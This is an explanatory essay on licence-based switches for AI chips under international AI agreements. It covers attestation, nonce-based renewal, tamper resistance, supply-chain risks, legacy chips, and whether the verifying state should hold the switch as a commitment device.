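# Who holds the licence switch for AI chips: verifier control, exit costs and mutual control

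## Chips, agreements and the parties to a licence

A hardware licence for an AI chip is a signed digital permission that expires, and without a valid one the chip stops or slows down. Whoever can issue or withhold these licences holds a switch over the chip, even when someone else has the chip. Researchers have proposed using such licences to enforce export controls and, more ambitiously, to support international agreements on AI. Under such an agreement, states might promise not to train models above a certain size, and each would want proof that the others were complying. The proposals differ on who should hold the switch. If the party that checks compliance holds it, a chip owner who leaves the agreement loses computing power. This makes the owner's promise easier to believe, but it also gives the checking party power over the owner.

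### Why agreements attach to chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing hardware, or compute. Anyone can copy data without leaving a trace, and people can carry algorithms in their heads. Chips, by contrast, have serial numbers, and in quantity they fill large buildings and draw a lot of power. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025, therefore treats compute as the input that governments can most easily govern. It describes AI chips as "physical, countable", and they come from a very narrow supply chain. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates their fabrication.

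A chip count also limits how much a state can cheat. If a state owns 100,000 chips and can account for the work of 90,000, any hidden work has to run on the other 10,000. The limit is imperfect because a state could make chips in secret, and the best gaming processors are nearly as powerful as AI chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adds that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that monitoring would need.

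Knowing how many chips a state has does not reveal what the chips are doing. An inspector in a data centre can see the building's layout, the machines and the cables between them, but not what the machines are computing. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit requires the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in the code and the data. He compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges make reactor fuel and bomb material, and the bomb-maker only runs them longer and in a different configuration. From a distance, satellite images give only the rough scale of a data centre, and power readings can expose an undeclared one, but neither shows which program is running.

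Few owners would accept the obvious remedy of letting the inspector read the code and data, since that access would expose trade secrets and, in a military facility, much more. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that proves compliance can make a state less secure. Much of the technical work on AI agreements is meant to reduce this tradeoff by letting a chip prove one fact without revealing anything else.

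### Owner and verifier, verification and enforcement

The owner, often called the "Prover" in the literature, is the state or company that possesses the chips and must show that it keeps the agreement. The verifier is the state, group of states or institution that checks whether the owner complies. Shavit assumes that the owner is a "covert adversary", which would gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. The verifier can be a government supervising companies at home or a state checking on a rival abroad. Rival states usually have both roles, because each owns chips and wants to check the other's.

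Verification means checking whether a rule is kept, and enforcement means preventing a breach or penalising it. A speed camera checks whether drivers keep to a speed limit, while a limiter in the engine enforces it. Harack and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why an agreement needs both. In this standard model, two parties would each be better off if both held back, but each is tempted to defect. Restraint can last over repeated rounds if each side can detect defection and expects the other to punish defection. Verification provides the detection, but punishment has traditionally come from outside the monitoring system, through diplomacy, sanctions or, in extreme cases, war.

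A hardware licence builds part of the punishment for a violation into the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes this from on-chip verification, which lets a user prove a claim about a chip, such as how much computation went into a training run. An "operating license" is for cases where proof is missing or shows a violation, for example when the owner acquired the chip in breach of export controls or refuses to take part in a check that the law requires. The licence does not detect violations by itself, but Harack and colleagues think it makes some kinds of verification easier because it changes the timing. A verifier who must approve the next period of operation can ask questions before the computation happens instead of having to reconstruct it afterwards.

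### Signatures, the root of trust and attestation

Both jobs depend on the digital signature. A signer has two matching keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. To sign a message, the signer reduces it to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and transforms the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message and that the holder of the private key produced it. If someone alters a single character of the message, the check fails. The security of ordinary Internet traffic relies on the same family of techniques.

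Machines can sign too. A manufacturer can build a private key into a chip, and this key is the chip's root of trust, on which every later proof of its identity and state depends. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, already has one. With such a key the chip can perform remote attestation, which in simplified form runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, so that the owner cannot replay an old answer.
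2. The chip computes a hash of the firmware (its built-in control software) and of the other code it is running.
3. It signs the hash together with the random number and sends both back.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's public key, and the hash against the version of the code that it expects.

If everything matches, the verifier knows that a particular chip is running particular code, without having to visit the chip or even know where it is. According to CNAS, Google uses on-chip mechanisms for a similar purpose, to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centres. Attestation identifies the code, but it gives information about the purpose of a computation only if that code also records the relevant facts.

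The whole chain depends on the chip's private key staying secret. An owner who extracts the key can sign any statement, and the owner has constant physical access to the chip. Shavit took it as common knowledge among hardware-security specialists that unlimited physical access can defeat these protections. He therefore kept human inspectors in his scheme to look for the physical damage that most such attacks leave.

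With a licence, the issuer signs the permission, and the chip checks it with the issuer's public key before it runs. Intel introduced a mild version of this for its server processors in January 2023, called On Demand. HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023) compared it to renting a movie. The processors came with certain accelerators, circuits that speed up particular jobs, locked. Customers paid to unlock them, either once or according to use. The programme now appears to have ended. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* cites the Linux news site Phoronix's finding that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website.

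Harack and colleagues cite On Demand as a precedent, and it does show the basic mechanism, in which what a processor can do depends on permission from someone other than its owner. It is a weaker precedent for the politics, because Intel's locks covered optional extras and customers who chose the one-time activation did not have to renew it. A licence under an AI agreement would cover the chip's main work and would expire repeatedly.

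### From monitoring to licensing

Shavit's March 2023 paper proposed inspecting chips rather than licensing them. Firmware interrupts each chip at random moments and stores a hash of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in the chip's memory. The chip's owner keeps a record of each training run, and inspectors check whether the hashes on a random sample of chips fit those records. A sample is enough because a large run leaves traces on many chips, and inspectors need to find only one incriminating chip.

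Inspections look more practical for catching large training runs than small ones. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to sample for a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. For an owner of 100,000 chips, catching a run of about 10^25 arithmetic operations would require 771 inspections a year. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which used about a thirtieth of that computation, would require 24,300. Shavit estimated that monitoring ten million somewhat faster chips worldwide for runs of the larger size would require roughly 232,000 inspections a year. This would take about 232 inspectors if each checked a thousand chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

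All of this is verification after the fact, and governments still have to decide what to do once inspectors have found a breach. One variant in the paper comes close to a switch, because the chip sends its signed hash to a server that the verifier trusts and cannot resume work until the server acknowledges receipt.

Licences in the full sense became prominent in January 2024, when two American reports were published ten days apart. CNAS proposed a security module on every high-end data-centre chip that would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where applicable, a current licence. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. The other report, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Harack and colleagues also cite it as a source for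 chip licensing. In both reports, the immediate use was export control. In April, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) described a simpler version that a firmware update could deliver, perhaps within a year, to existing chips with fairly common security features. By 2025, surveys of the field routinely included the idea. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists offline licensing alongside location verification.

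In these early designs, there is little question about who holds the switch. The manufacturer or a regulator renews the key in the CNAS design, and a regulator does in Petrie's. This makes sense for export controls, where one government sets the terms on which a chip leaves the country, but it works less well between two powers that regard each other as equals.

The flexHEG proposal starts from that second situation. A flexHEG, or flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a second processor that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, monitors everything that goes in or out, and can enforce rules that its controllers may later update. An interim report appeared in August 2024, followed in April 2025 by a three-part study commissioned by ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues,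 2025) gives the overview, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) covers the uses between states.

The argument for flexHEG is that rival powers could use a third party to check and enforce their agreements but would struggle to find one they all trust, and that open, auditable hardware might serve instead. Such a processor could require a valid licence, among other rules. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues also suggest a compulsory firmware update, for instance every three months, without which the processor would block the chip. This would work much like a licence. They allow for the rules to be set by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. The hardware reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it, because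 somebody still has to control the updates.

Harack and colleagues considered the same choice for licences and distinguished three ways to control licensing. The owner can run the licensing system while the verifier monitors every licence it issues. An owner who leaves the agreement then keeps full use of its chips, which makes the agreement easier to break. If the verifier runs the system instead, an owner who leaves can no longer license its own hardware. The owner therefore loses more by leaving, and the verifier gains what they call "some arbitrary political control" over whether the owner can use its machines. In the third arrangement, several parties share the power to grant licences and decide by a voting rule, presumably one that prevents any party from granting a licence alone. If the rule requires unanimity, each party has a veto.

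In July 2025, who would hold the licence switch was still a choice between designs. Harack and colleagues rated an agreement to regulate data-centre computations as impossible to verify if states implemented it then, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. That rating suggests that no AI agreement then in force relied on chip licences. New on-chip features would also take several years to spread, since manufacturers would have to build them into new chips and owners would have to retire the old ones.

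## How a chip licence works and how far it can be trusted

To renew its licence, a chip sends a short request to the licensing authority, meaning whoever holds the licence switch, and receives a signed permission in return. The two need no direct connection, since the owner can carry the messages between them. Put together from the published designs, one renewal runs as follows:

1. The chip generates a large random number, called a nonce because it is good for one use only, and remembers it.
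2. The owner sends the nonce to the authority, along with the chip's serial number and a fresh attestation of the code on the chip.
3. The authority checks the chip's identity, its firmware version and whether anything stands against renewal, such as a failed inspection.
4. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that contains the nonce and either an expiry date or a usage allowance, which is a fixed amount of work.
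5. The chip checks the signature against the authority's public key, and the nonce against the one it remembers. If both match, it resets its counter to the new allowance.
6. The counter runs down as the chip works, and the chip needs another licence before it reaches zero.

Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) measures the allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Every AI chip can already count them, and they closely track running time, so they give regulators a simple quantity to write rules about. His sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip that ticks two billion times a second would use up in a little under six days. If the owner switches the chip off, it loses any cycles left on its current licence, because the design has no safe place to store the remaining count.

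*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a counter that reduces a chip's allowance by one with each operation, so a chip that stays powered but idle keeps its allowance for later. To enforce an expiry date instead, the chip needs a clock that the owner cannot set back, so Petrie and Aarne list a reliable real-time clock among the things a flexHEG processor should have.

### When no licence comes

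In the firmware design, a chip without a licence reports an error, requests more licences and does no computation until one arrives. The RAND scheme instead cuts an unlicensed processor to 1 per cent of its normal performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). For training a large model, this is little better than a shutdown, since 100,000 chips at that rate do the work of 1,000. An authority could also set a level between shutdown and full performance, which would give rivals something to bargain with.

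In all these schemes, the chip stops or slows unless it receives a message. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep pressing. Petrie's reason for this design is that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an Internet connection.

A chip cannot determine why a licence has failed to arrive. The authority may have refused it, a cable may have failed, or someone may have destroyed the signing keys, in which case every chip that depends on them would stop permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backup copies of the keys in several places, issuing licences that last for days, and having emergency ways of delivering them, such as satellite links or a courier with a storage device.

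Longer licences protect honest owners from outages, but they also lengthen the breakout window, the time an owner's chips keep running after the owner leaves the agreement. Each day added to the licence gives an owner who leaves another day of computing.

### Why the challenge must be fresh

Suppose licences last a month and carry only a chip's identity and a running number. An owner who plans to leave could collect twelve in advance and run the chip for a year after the authority stops signing. The basic version of the firmware design allows this. The chip records the number of each licence it uses and then accepts only higher numbers, which prevents reuse but not stockpiling. Petrie recommends storing a few licences so that chips do not stop unnecessarily. To limit stockpiling, he proposes that regulators demand attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

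A nonce deals with the problem more directly, because the authority cannot sign next month's licence until next month's nonce exists. The 2024 paper offers nonces as an alternative for chips without suitable secure memory, and the 2025 design relies on them. Petrie estimates that after 36 trillion licences, a new 128-bit nonce would have about a one in 10^25 chance of matching an earlier one.

The owner then holds at most one licence lifetime, provided that each new licence replaces the remaining allowance, as in step 5. In Petrie's 2025 design, a valid licence adds to the allowance instead. An owner could therefore renew several times in one week and build up a balance on the chip, unless the authority refused to sign again until the last allowance was nearly used up. Either replacing the allowance or delaying renewal would restore the limit, but the parties would have to agree on one rule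 and check that the chips follow it.

### Offline and online licences

Offline licensing works without a reliable connection. An owner can keep chips in an air-gapped facility, which has no network link to the outside, and send the chips' licence requests by e-mail or through a web form. These renewals take staff time, so the licences need to last longer. Limited memory can also make longer licences necessary. The firmware may have to record used licences in memory that the chip can write only once, and Petrie guesses that a chip has tens or hundreds of such bits to spare. If each licence uses one bit, a chip with 60 spare bits could accept one licence a month for only five years.

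Online licensing needs a steady connection, which allows renewals to be hours or minutes apart. Such frequent renewals shorten the breakout window. They also make tampering harder to hide, because anyone who alters a chip has to finish between two renewals. A late request can prompt an inspection, but it proves little by itself because AI chips often break down. The authority would need other evidence, such as camera footage or power readings, before it accused anyone.

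Military operators and others with secrets to protect are likely to prefer the offline version, but even that sends some data out of the building. Petrie's 2025 design uses so many separate locks on each chip that their nonces total about ten kilobytes. He concedes that this may worry operators of air-gapped data centres, who would have to be sure that these random-looking numbers contained no stolen data.

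### Chip or rack, machine or workload

A lock can sit inside each chip or around a larger unit. Training a large model takes many chips, and Nvidia already makes a rack-sized machine with 72 chips, so one lock per rack would cover a useful amount of computing. An owner with 100,000 chips in such racks would need fewer than 1,400 locks.

The chips inside a locked rack are still ordinary chips. An owner who leaves the agreement may be able to rebuild them into machines without the lock, whereas a lock inside the chip would stay with it. Repairs are also awkward, because an inspector might have to be present whenever a technician opened a sealed rack. Petrie and Aarne leave open the size of the enclosure, which could hold one chip, many chips in a rack, or more. If it holds only one chip, they would ideally encrypt the data that leaves the enclosure, which adds work to every exchange between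 chips.

Designers also have to decide what the licence permits. Both of Petrie's designs use a general operating licence, under which the chip runs or stops regardless of the program. He thought the firmware for this was probably simpler than the firmware for Nvidia's 2021 restrictions on cryptocurrency mining, which had to distinguish mining from other work.

Under workload approval, the authority would instead license a particular training run or set of model weights. Petrie mentions this as future work. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the flexHEG idea, also allows for rules on the type and size of computations. The hardware would then have to identify what it was running, and the authority might learn far more about the owner's business. Ansari rates a version in which several parties must approve each training run as speculative. No prototype exists, and nobody has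 settled what happens if one party fails to respond or how much delay the approvals would add.

Petrie and Aarne describe an intermediate design in which auditors would collect evidence about how the owner had used its chips, and the authority would renew the general licence only if that evidence showed compliance. The chip would not need to recognise workloads. But a forbidden run shorter than the licence lifetime could finish before the authority had a chance to refuse renewal.

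### The designs and their readiness

Petrie's firmware lock is the quickest of the proposals to build. It needs a chip that runs only firmware signed by its manufacturer, blocks any return to older versions and has memory that outsiders cannot easily rewrite. Nvidia's product description implies that the H100 meets these conditions, although Petrie could not tell how much of the secure memory was free. The main limit, according to Petrie, is that physical attacks can defeat a lock built without new hardware. He thought these attacks might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The licences and the approval process could stay the same when stronger hardware arrived, so work on the firmware version would not be wasted.

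His 2025 design builds the lock into the circuits. Thousands of small "security blocks" are spread across the chip. Each checks its own licence and controls a simple but essential function, such as routing data. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add about half a per cent to the 80 billion on an H100. In the main version, the blocks contain only the authority's public key, so the chip holds no secret to steal.

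Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a secret billion-dollar project outside any government. He treats defence against a state that openly attacks chips in its possession as the more ambitious case. The design would need considerable work from leading chip designers, and a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate computing.

Ansari doubts that the transistor budget is large enough. Makers of payment cards have found that protection against electrical measurement and interference takes up space, and the published design seems to leave little room for it. The objection looks stronger against Petrie's alternative blocks, which store secrets, than against the main version, which has none to leak. Even if the blocks tripled in size, 10,000 of them would add only about 1.5 per cent to the H100's transistor count. The extra design work is harder to estimate.

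According to Ansari's account of the RAND study, the H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and power use, which designers could adapt to enforce a licence's limits. But the manufacturer built those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari therefore considers this the cheapest approach but the weakest against a determined owner. The CNAS (2024) scheme relies on a security module. In December 2024, CNAS also urged the American government to fund research and to exempt exported chips from new restrictions if they had approved security features. The exemption would give manufacturers a commercial reason to build those features.

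FlexHEG has the most demanding specification. The *flex HEGs memo* requires that any bypass of the check, even by highly sophisticated tampering, make the device permanently inoperable. Petrie and Aarne consider less complete versions that could arrive sooner. A manufacturer could build the extra processor into new chips, or a third party could attach it to existing machines, for instance by replacing the network card. Building it in gives the best security but requires the chip designer's help. Their rough guess is that the added cost would be a significant burden above 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulation required it, and 20 per cent with high-level political support. The prototype they mention takes detailed power measurements and is still far from a lock in a sealed enclosure.

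The estimates of how long all this would take differ widely:

| Design | Development | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware lock (Petrie) | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a more robust version | Within a year in the best case, including chips already sold |
| Embedded off-switches (Petrie) | Years, without a precise figure | Longer still |
| On-chip mechanisms (CNAS, as reported by Ansari) | 18 months to 4 years | A further 4 years |
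| Integrated flexHEG (Petrie and Aarne) | 1 to 4 years to reach all leading designs | A further 2.7 to 3.9 years |

The flexHEG figures add up to between 3.7 and 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. But Petrie and Aarne, writing in April 2025, wanted the system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because developers may keep using the data centres of 2025 to 2030 long afterwards. They could expect to meet that date with integrated hardware only if development took close to the shortest time in their range.

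A year later the hardware versions were still at the research stage. Ansari reviewed the published literature in April 2026 and sorted 20 mechanisms into four grades, from currently deployable to speculative. Hardware-enforced licensing, embedded off-switches and remote disablement were all graded "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari rated attestation with existing commercial chips higher, as near-term, and rated licensing by law alone, where developers report large training runs to a regulator, as currently deployable.

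Ansari chose the more cautious grade where sources disagreed, and a literature review would miss an unpublished prototype at a chip company. Petrie's one-year figure was an estimate of engineering time, not a forecast that any manufacturer would try. The two assessments are compatible because a weak lock may be quick to build, while one fit for a treaty between rivals still needs research. Ansari adds that governments can require such features only while a few firms make nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration may fade in about the time the research takes.

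### Tamper resistance against a state

Tamper-evident hardware shows traces when someone interferes with it. Tamper-responsive hardware goes further and erases its secrets or disables itself.

Traces of tampering are enough to deter an owner that still wants to appear compliant, like the covert adversary in Shavit's inspection scheme, but not one that has announced its exit. Petrie and Aarne therefore conclude that promises about future use need a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the chip before an attacker can get past the lock.

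Ansari argues for tamper evidence, modelled on nuclear inspections, and holds that even a state with specialised laboratories could not plausibly open and alter thousands of chips one by one. This is a good argument while an agreement is in force. After exit, evidence of tampering no longer restrains the owner, and the only remaining obstacle is the number of chips to alter. The lock would then have to make each chip take so much work to unlock that a large fleet stayed idle for months or years. Petrie's thousands of blocks are meant to do this, but until there are working prototypes, nobody can test how long such a lock would last against a state.

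Existing certificates do not settle the question either. FIPS 140-3, an American standard, covers the physical protection of devices that store cryptographic keys. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, points out that the standard was not explicitly written with state attackers in mind. The agenda calls for stricter specifications, with active intrusion detection and automatic erasure of secrets. It estimates the same development time as CNAS did two and a half years earlier.

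When Petrie and Aarne surveyed the market in 2025, four devices from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under the FIPS 140 programme. Nobody had publicly broken them, although an older IBM device had been broken, and it was unclear how well they would resist an attack by a state. These devices are cryptographic processors, and an enclosure for an AI chip has to let out much more heat than theirs. It must also rarely raise a false alarm, since each one could make a working chip unusable.

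The switch also depends on a secret held outside the chip, the authority's private key. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences, no matter how good the chip's enclosure was. Petrie recommends specialised secure storage, separate keys for different batches of chips, and splitting the power to sign licences among several parties.

### Supply chains and finished chips

The verifier may suspect that a chip was made with a hidden function that lets it run without a licence, and the owner may suspect one that stops the chip despite a valid licence or leaks data. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements that builds on controls from the American standards institute NIST, warns that a backdoor installed during manufacture can bypass all other protections. It asks chip providers to guard against tampering during design, manufacturing and integration. Ansari considers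 such tampering the more serious threat from states, because a change to the design or at the factory affects an entire production run.

Inspectors cannot settle the matter by examining the finished chip. An advanced AI chip has tens of billions of transistors spread across dozens of layers, and no known technique can image them all and leave the chip working. In theory, an inspector could map the chip by photographing each layer with a scanning microscope and then stripping it off to reach the next. This would destroy the chip, and it is unclear whether it is feasible for the most advanced chips. There is also no known way to prove that another chip is identical to the one that was mapped.

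Petrie suggests taking a random sample of chips apart and imaging them. If the imaging works, the value of sampling depends on how many altered chips a cheat needs. If one chip in a hundred contains a hidden function, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one chip among 100,000 is altered, the chance falls to 0.3 per cent. Sampling could therefore deter an owner who wants to run a large fleet without licences. It offers much less protection against spying, because a single altered chip in the right place may be enough.

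The two sides could instead supervise design and production together, but TSMC and Nvidia would have to expose valuable trade secrets, and their governments would probably see that as a security risk. The two sides could also put the lock in a simpler component. Inspectors can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features, and a lock needs far less computing power than an AI chip.

FlexHEG keeps its checking processor small, separate and open to audit. Petrie and Aarne also consider having processors from three manufacturers check each other's results, although one compromised processor might then be able to sabotage the chip. They acknowledge a more basic conflict, because spreading the lock throughout the AI chip makes it harder for the owner to disable but also harder for outsiders to audit. A separate processor is easier to inspect but may be easier to disconnect.

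### Older chips

Chips already in use can receive only a firmware lock or an added device. Petrie proposes that governments compel owners to install the firmware where the law allows it. Elsewhere, owners might have to install it to keep their warranty or to retain favourable treatment when they apply for more chips. Each chip could then attest that it had the new firmware and could no longer return to the old version. These incentives depend on owners wanting something from the seller, so they have little effect on a state that obtained its chips through smugglers or no longer expects to buy any.

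An attached device avoids the wait for new chips. Petrie and Aarne think it would be especially useful in countries that may not buy Nvidia's newest generation and so would not receive chips with built-in locks. But an attacker may find the device easier to separate from the AI chip, so it would need its own protective enclosure.

Otherwise, the old chips have to become obsolete. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, Petrie and Aarne estimated that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. This assumes the world's computing power keeps growing rapidly, and slower growth would keep old chips useful for longer.

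The estimate also applies only to frontier work. Developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of performance, as Ansari notes, so chips too weak for the newest models can still produce systems that once required better hardware. Ansari also cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents, linked by ordinary Internet connections, but it remains unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.

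As long as unlicensed chips remain useful, the switch controls only part of an owner's computing power. A state with 60,000 licensed chips and 40,000 older, unlicensed ones would still have the 40,000 after its licences lapsed, and how much it lost by leaving would depend on what those older chips could do.

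## Verifier control as a commitment device

A chip owner can promise to keep an agreement, but an owner that meant to cheat would make the same promise. A commitment device makes breaking a promise more harmful to the party that gave it, so that others have a reason to believe the promise. The case for letting the verifier hold the licence switch is that an owner that breaks the agreement would lose the use of its chips, and both sides know this in advance.

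### Binding oneself

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that people can gain by giving up choices. He described the essence of such tactics as "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. If he says $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. But if he makes an enforceable bet that he will lose $5,000 if he pays more, any price above $16,000 costs him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 as his limit.

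The seller can still get out by finding the person on the other side of the bet and offering them a modest sum to cancel it. A commitment therefore holds only as long as the person who can release the buyer from it refuses to do so.

Schelling uses "promise" to mean a commitment that the other party wants. An agreement needs one whenever somebody would otherwise gain by cheating. His example is a corporation's legal right to be sued, which makes lenders and customers more willing to deal with the firm because they can take it to court. A licence switch could help a chip owner in the same way, because a rival who can hurt the owner has more reason to rely on its word.

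### Economic hostages

Rival states have no court that can order them to comply. Firms are often in a similar position, because enforcing a complicated contract in court costs more, and courts understand such contracts less well, than lawyers and economists tend to assume. Firms therefore use other devices, which the economist Oliver Williamson compared in *Credible Commitments* (1983) to the hostages that rulers once exchanged. An economic hostage is something valuable that a party forfeits if it breaks a bargain.

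Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) contains a simple model of how this works. A supplier can serve a buyer more cheaply with specialised equipment, but the equipment is wasted if the buyer cancels. Suppose, for illustration, that the equipment costs $15 and making the product then costs $20. The product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the buyer learns it only after the supplier has paid for the equipment.

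Without a hostage, the supplier must charge $50 to break even. The buyer cancels whenever the product is worth less than that, which is half the time, so the supplier has to recover the whole cost of the equipment from the other half. If the buyer pledges $15, which the supplier keeps on cancellation, the price falls to $35 and the buyer goes ahead whenever the product is worth more than $20, which is 80 per cent of the time. The supplier breaks even in both cases, but the buyer benefits from giving the hostage because its average gain rises from $12.50 to $17.

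A state that limits its own AI work because a rival has promised to do the same is in the supplier's position, since it will have fallen behind for nothing if the rival backs out. The state is more willing to accept limits if the rival gives security for its promise. A chip owner might therefore hand over the licence switch out of self-interest, in return for restraint it could not otherwise get from the other state.

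The comparison is imperfect, because the supplier keeps the $15 as compensation, whereas a verifier that stops a rival's chips gets no computing power from them and benefits only because the rival cannot use them either. Williamson also reserved the term "credible commitments" for "reciprocal acts designed to safeguard a relationship", and contrasted them with credible threats, by which one party tries to gain an advantage over a rival. A switch that only one side holds is partly a commitment and partly a threat.

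### Leaving with and without the switch

In the owner-held system that Harack and colleagues describe, an owner who leaves the agreement can send the monitors away and keep signing licences. The verifier then has to respond by other means, such as sanctions or ending its own restraint. In a verifier-held system, the chips stop working when their current licences run out, unless the owner can unlock them.

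In ordinary operation, an observer might not notice who holds the switch, since the chips request and receive licences either way. Both arrangements can also help reveal a breach, but only verifier control creates an exit cost that does not depend on outside punishment.

For that cost to make the owner's promise believable, four things have to be true:

1. The owner needs the computing power of its licensed chips.
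2. The owner cannot soon unlock or replace them.
3. The verifier will withhold licences after a breach.
4. The verifier will keep renewing licences as long as the owner complies.

Such an arrangement can fail if the holder overestimates what the hostage is worth to the other side, or is unwilling to impose the penalty. Both happened in a story Friedman tells in *The Hostage Problem*. King Stephen of England took William, the son of his opponent John Marshal, as a hostage for a promised surrender. John used the delay to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son, and the hammer and anvil with which to make more. Stephen could not bring himself to carry out the threat.

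### How much the chips matter

One party can rarely be sure what another values. Schelling wrote that a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court as a hostage may be unable to convince the enemy that he does not secretly dislike her. The value of chips held as hostages is easier to judge, because they have a market price and a rental price, and a verifier can see how many businesses and public services depend on them. But the verifier cannot see how much a government would sacrifice for a military advantage, so it may know the chips' price and still misjudge whether their owner would give them up.

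The more serious difficulty is that an owner could finish a forbidden training run and then leave, taking the trained model with it. Losing most of its chips would not undo the training, but it would limit how far the owner could use the model, because running millions of copies or training a successor takes a great many chips. That limit would matter less if a few copies were enough to do the damage, or if the owner had plenty of unlicensed chips.

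The owner can also influence which chips it pledges. If it licenses its oldest chips and keeps the newest outside the scheme, it can meet a target based on the number of chips while giving up little. An agreement would need to define the pledge in terms of computing power and require a check that the licensed chips include those the owner would need most after leaving.

### Unlocking, domestic production and chips outside the scheme

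An owner who plans to leave the agreement can work out how to unlock its chips while still appearing to comply. Altering hundreds of thousands of chips by hand would be slow, but a software flaw might let the owner unlock them all within days. In the part of the flexHEG study on international uses, Aarne and Petrie say such a flaw is hard to rule out. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. The argument for a verifier-held switch therefore depends on stronger hardware that is still at the research stage.

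Replacement raises a similar problem, because an owner can begin replacing its chips before leaving. Aarne and Petrie write that a state able to make its own chips could leave gradually by going back to making them without locks. But they add that building and running chip factories takes time and that other states could react. Their proposed international body would keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, which would make unlocked production harder to hide. They note that, as of April 2025, no state had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. They suggest that states could deliberately spread the supply chain so that no state acquires one.

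This reply holds as long as the owner depends on imports. A state that builds up its own industry over ten years, openly and without breaching anything, shortens its replacement time each year, so the hostage loses value even though the number of licensed chips stays the same. The parties would have to review the arrangement regularly or extend the locks to the new factories' output. An owner that built the factories to become independent would have little reason to agree.

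Older, smuggled or secretly made chips that were never in the scheme weaken the argument in two ways. Their owner can use them for forbidden work before leaving the scheme and for any work afterwards. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding hidden data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. Several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run, so a verifier could not safely ignore small facilities.

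Licences do help with chips that disappear after joining the scheme. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government claims to have lost some chips that it has really moved to a secret site. If the verifier refuses to license the missing chips, they stop working within one licence lifetime, whether they were lost or stolen. The government can then show that they pose no danger, and the owner gains little by hiding them.

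### Withholding licences after a breach

A penalty deters nobody if its holder would rather not impose it. One online summary of Williamson's article dismisses the whole argument on the ground that the holder will carry out the penalty only if doing so is in its interest at the time, whatever the parties arranged earlier. Stopping 600,000 chips could hurt the verifier too. Its companies may use or finance the owner's data centres. Hospitals and banks in the owner's country may depend on those data centres, and the owner may retaliate.

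The chips stop working unless the verifier keeps signing licences, so it can respond to a breach without ordering an attack or persuading allies to join sanctions. After a serious breach, it also has its own reason to stop signing, because each new licence would give a rival computing power for a race against it. Schelling distinguishes a threat, which the speaker would prefer not to carry out, from a warning, which tells the other side what the speaker would want to do anyway. A statement that the verifier will refuse licences to an owner that openly leaves the agreement is closer to a warning.

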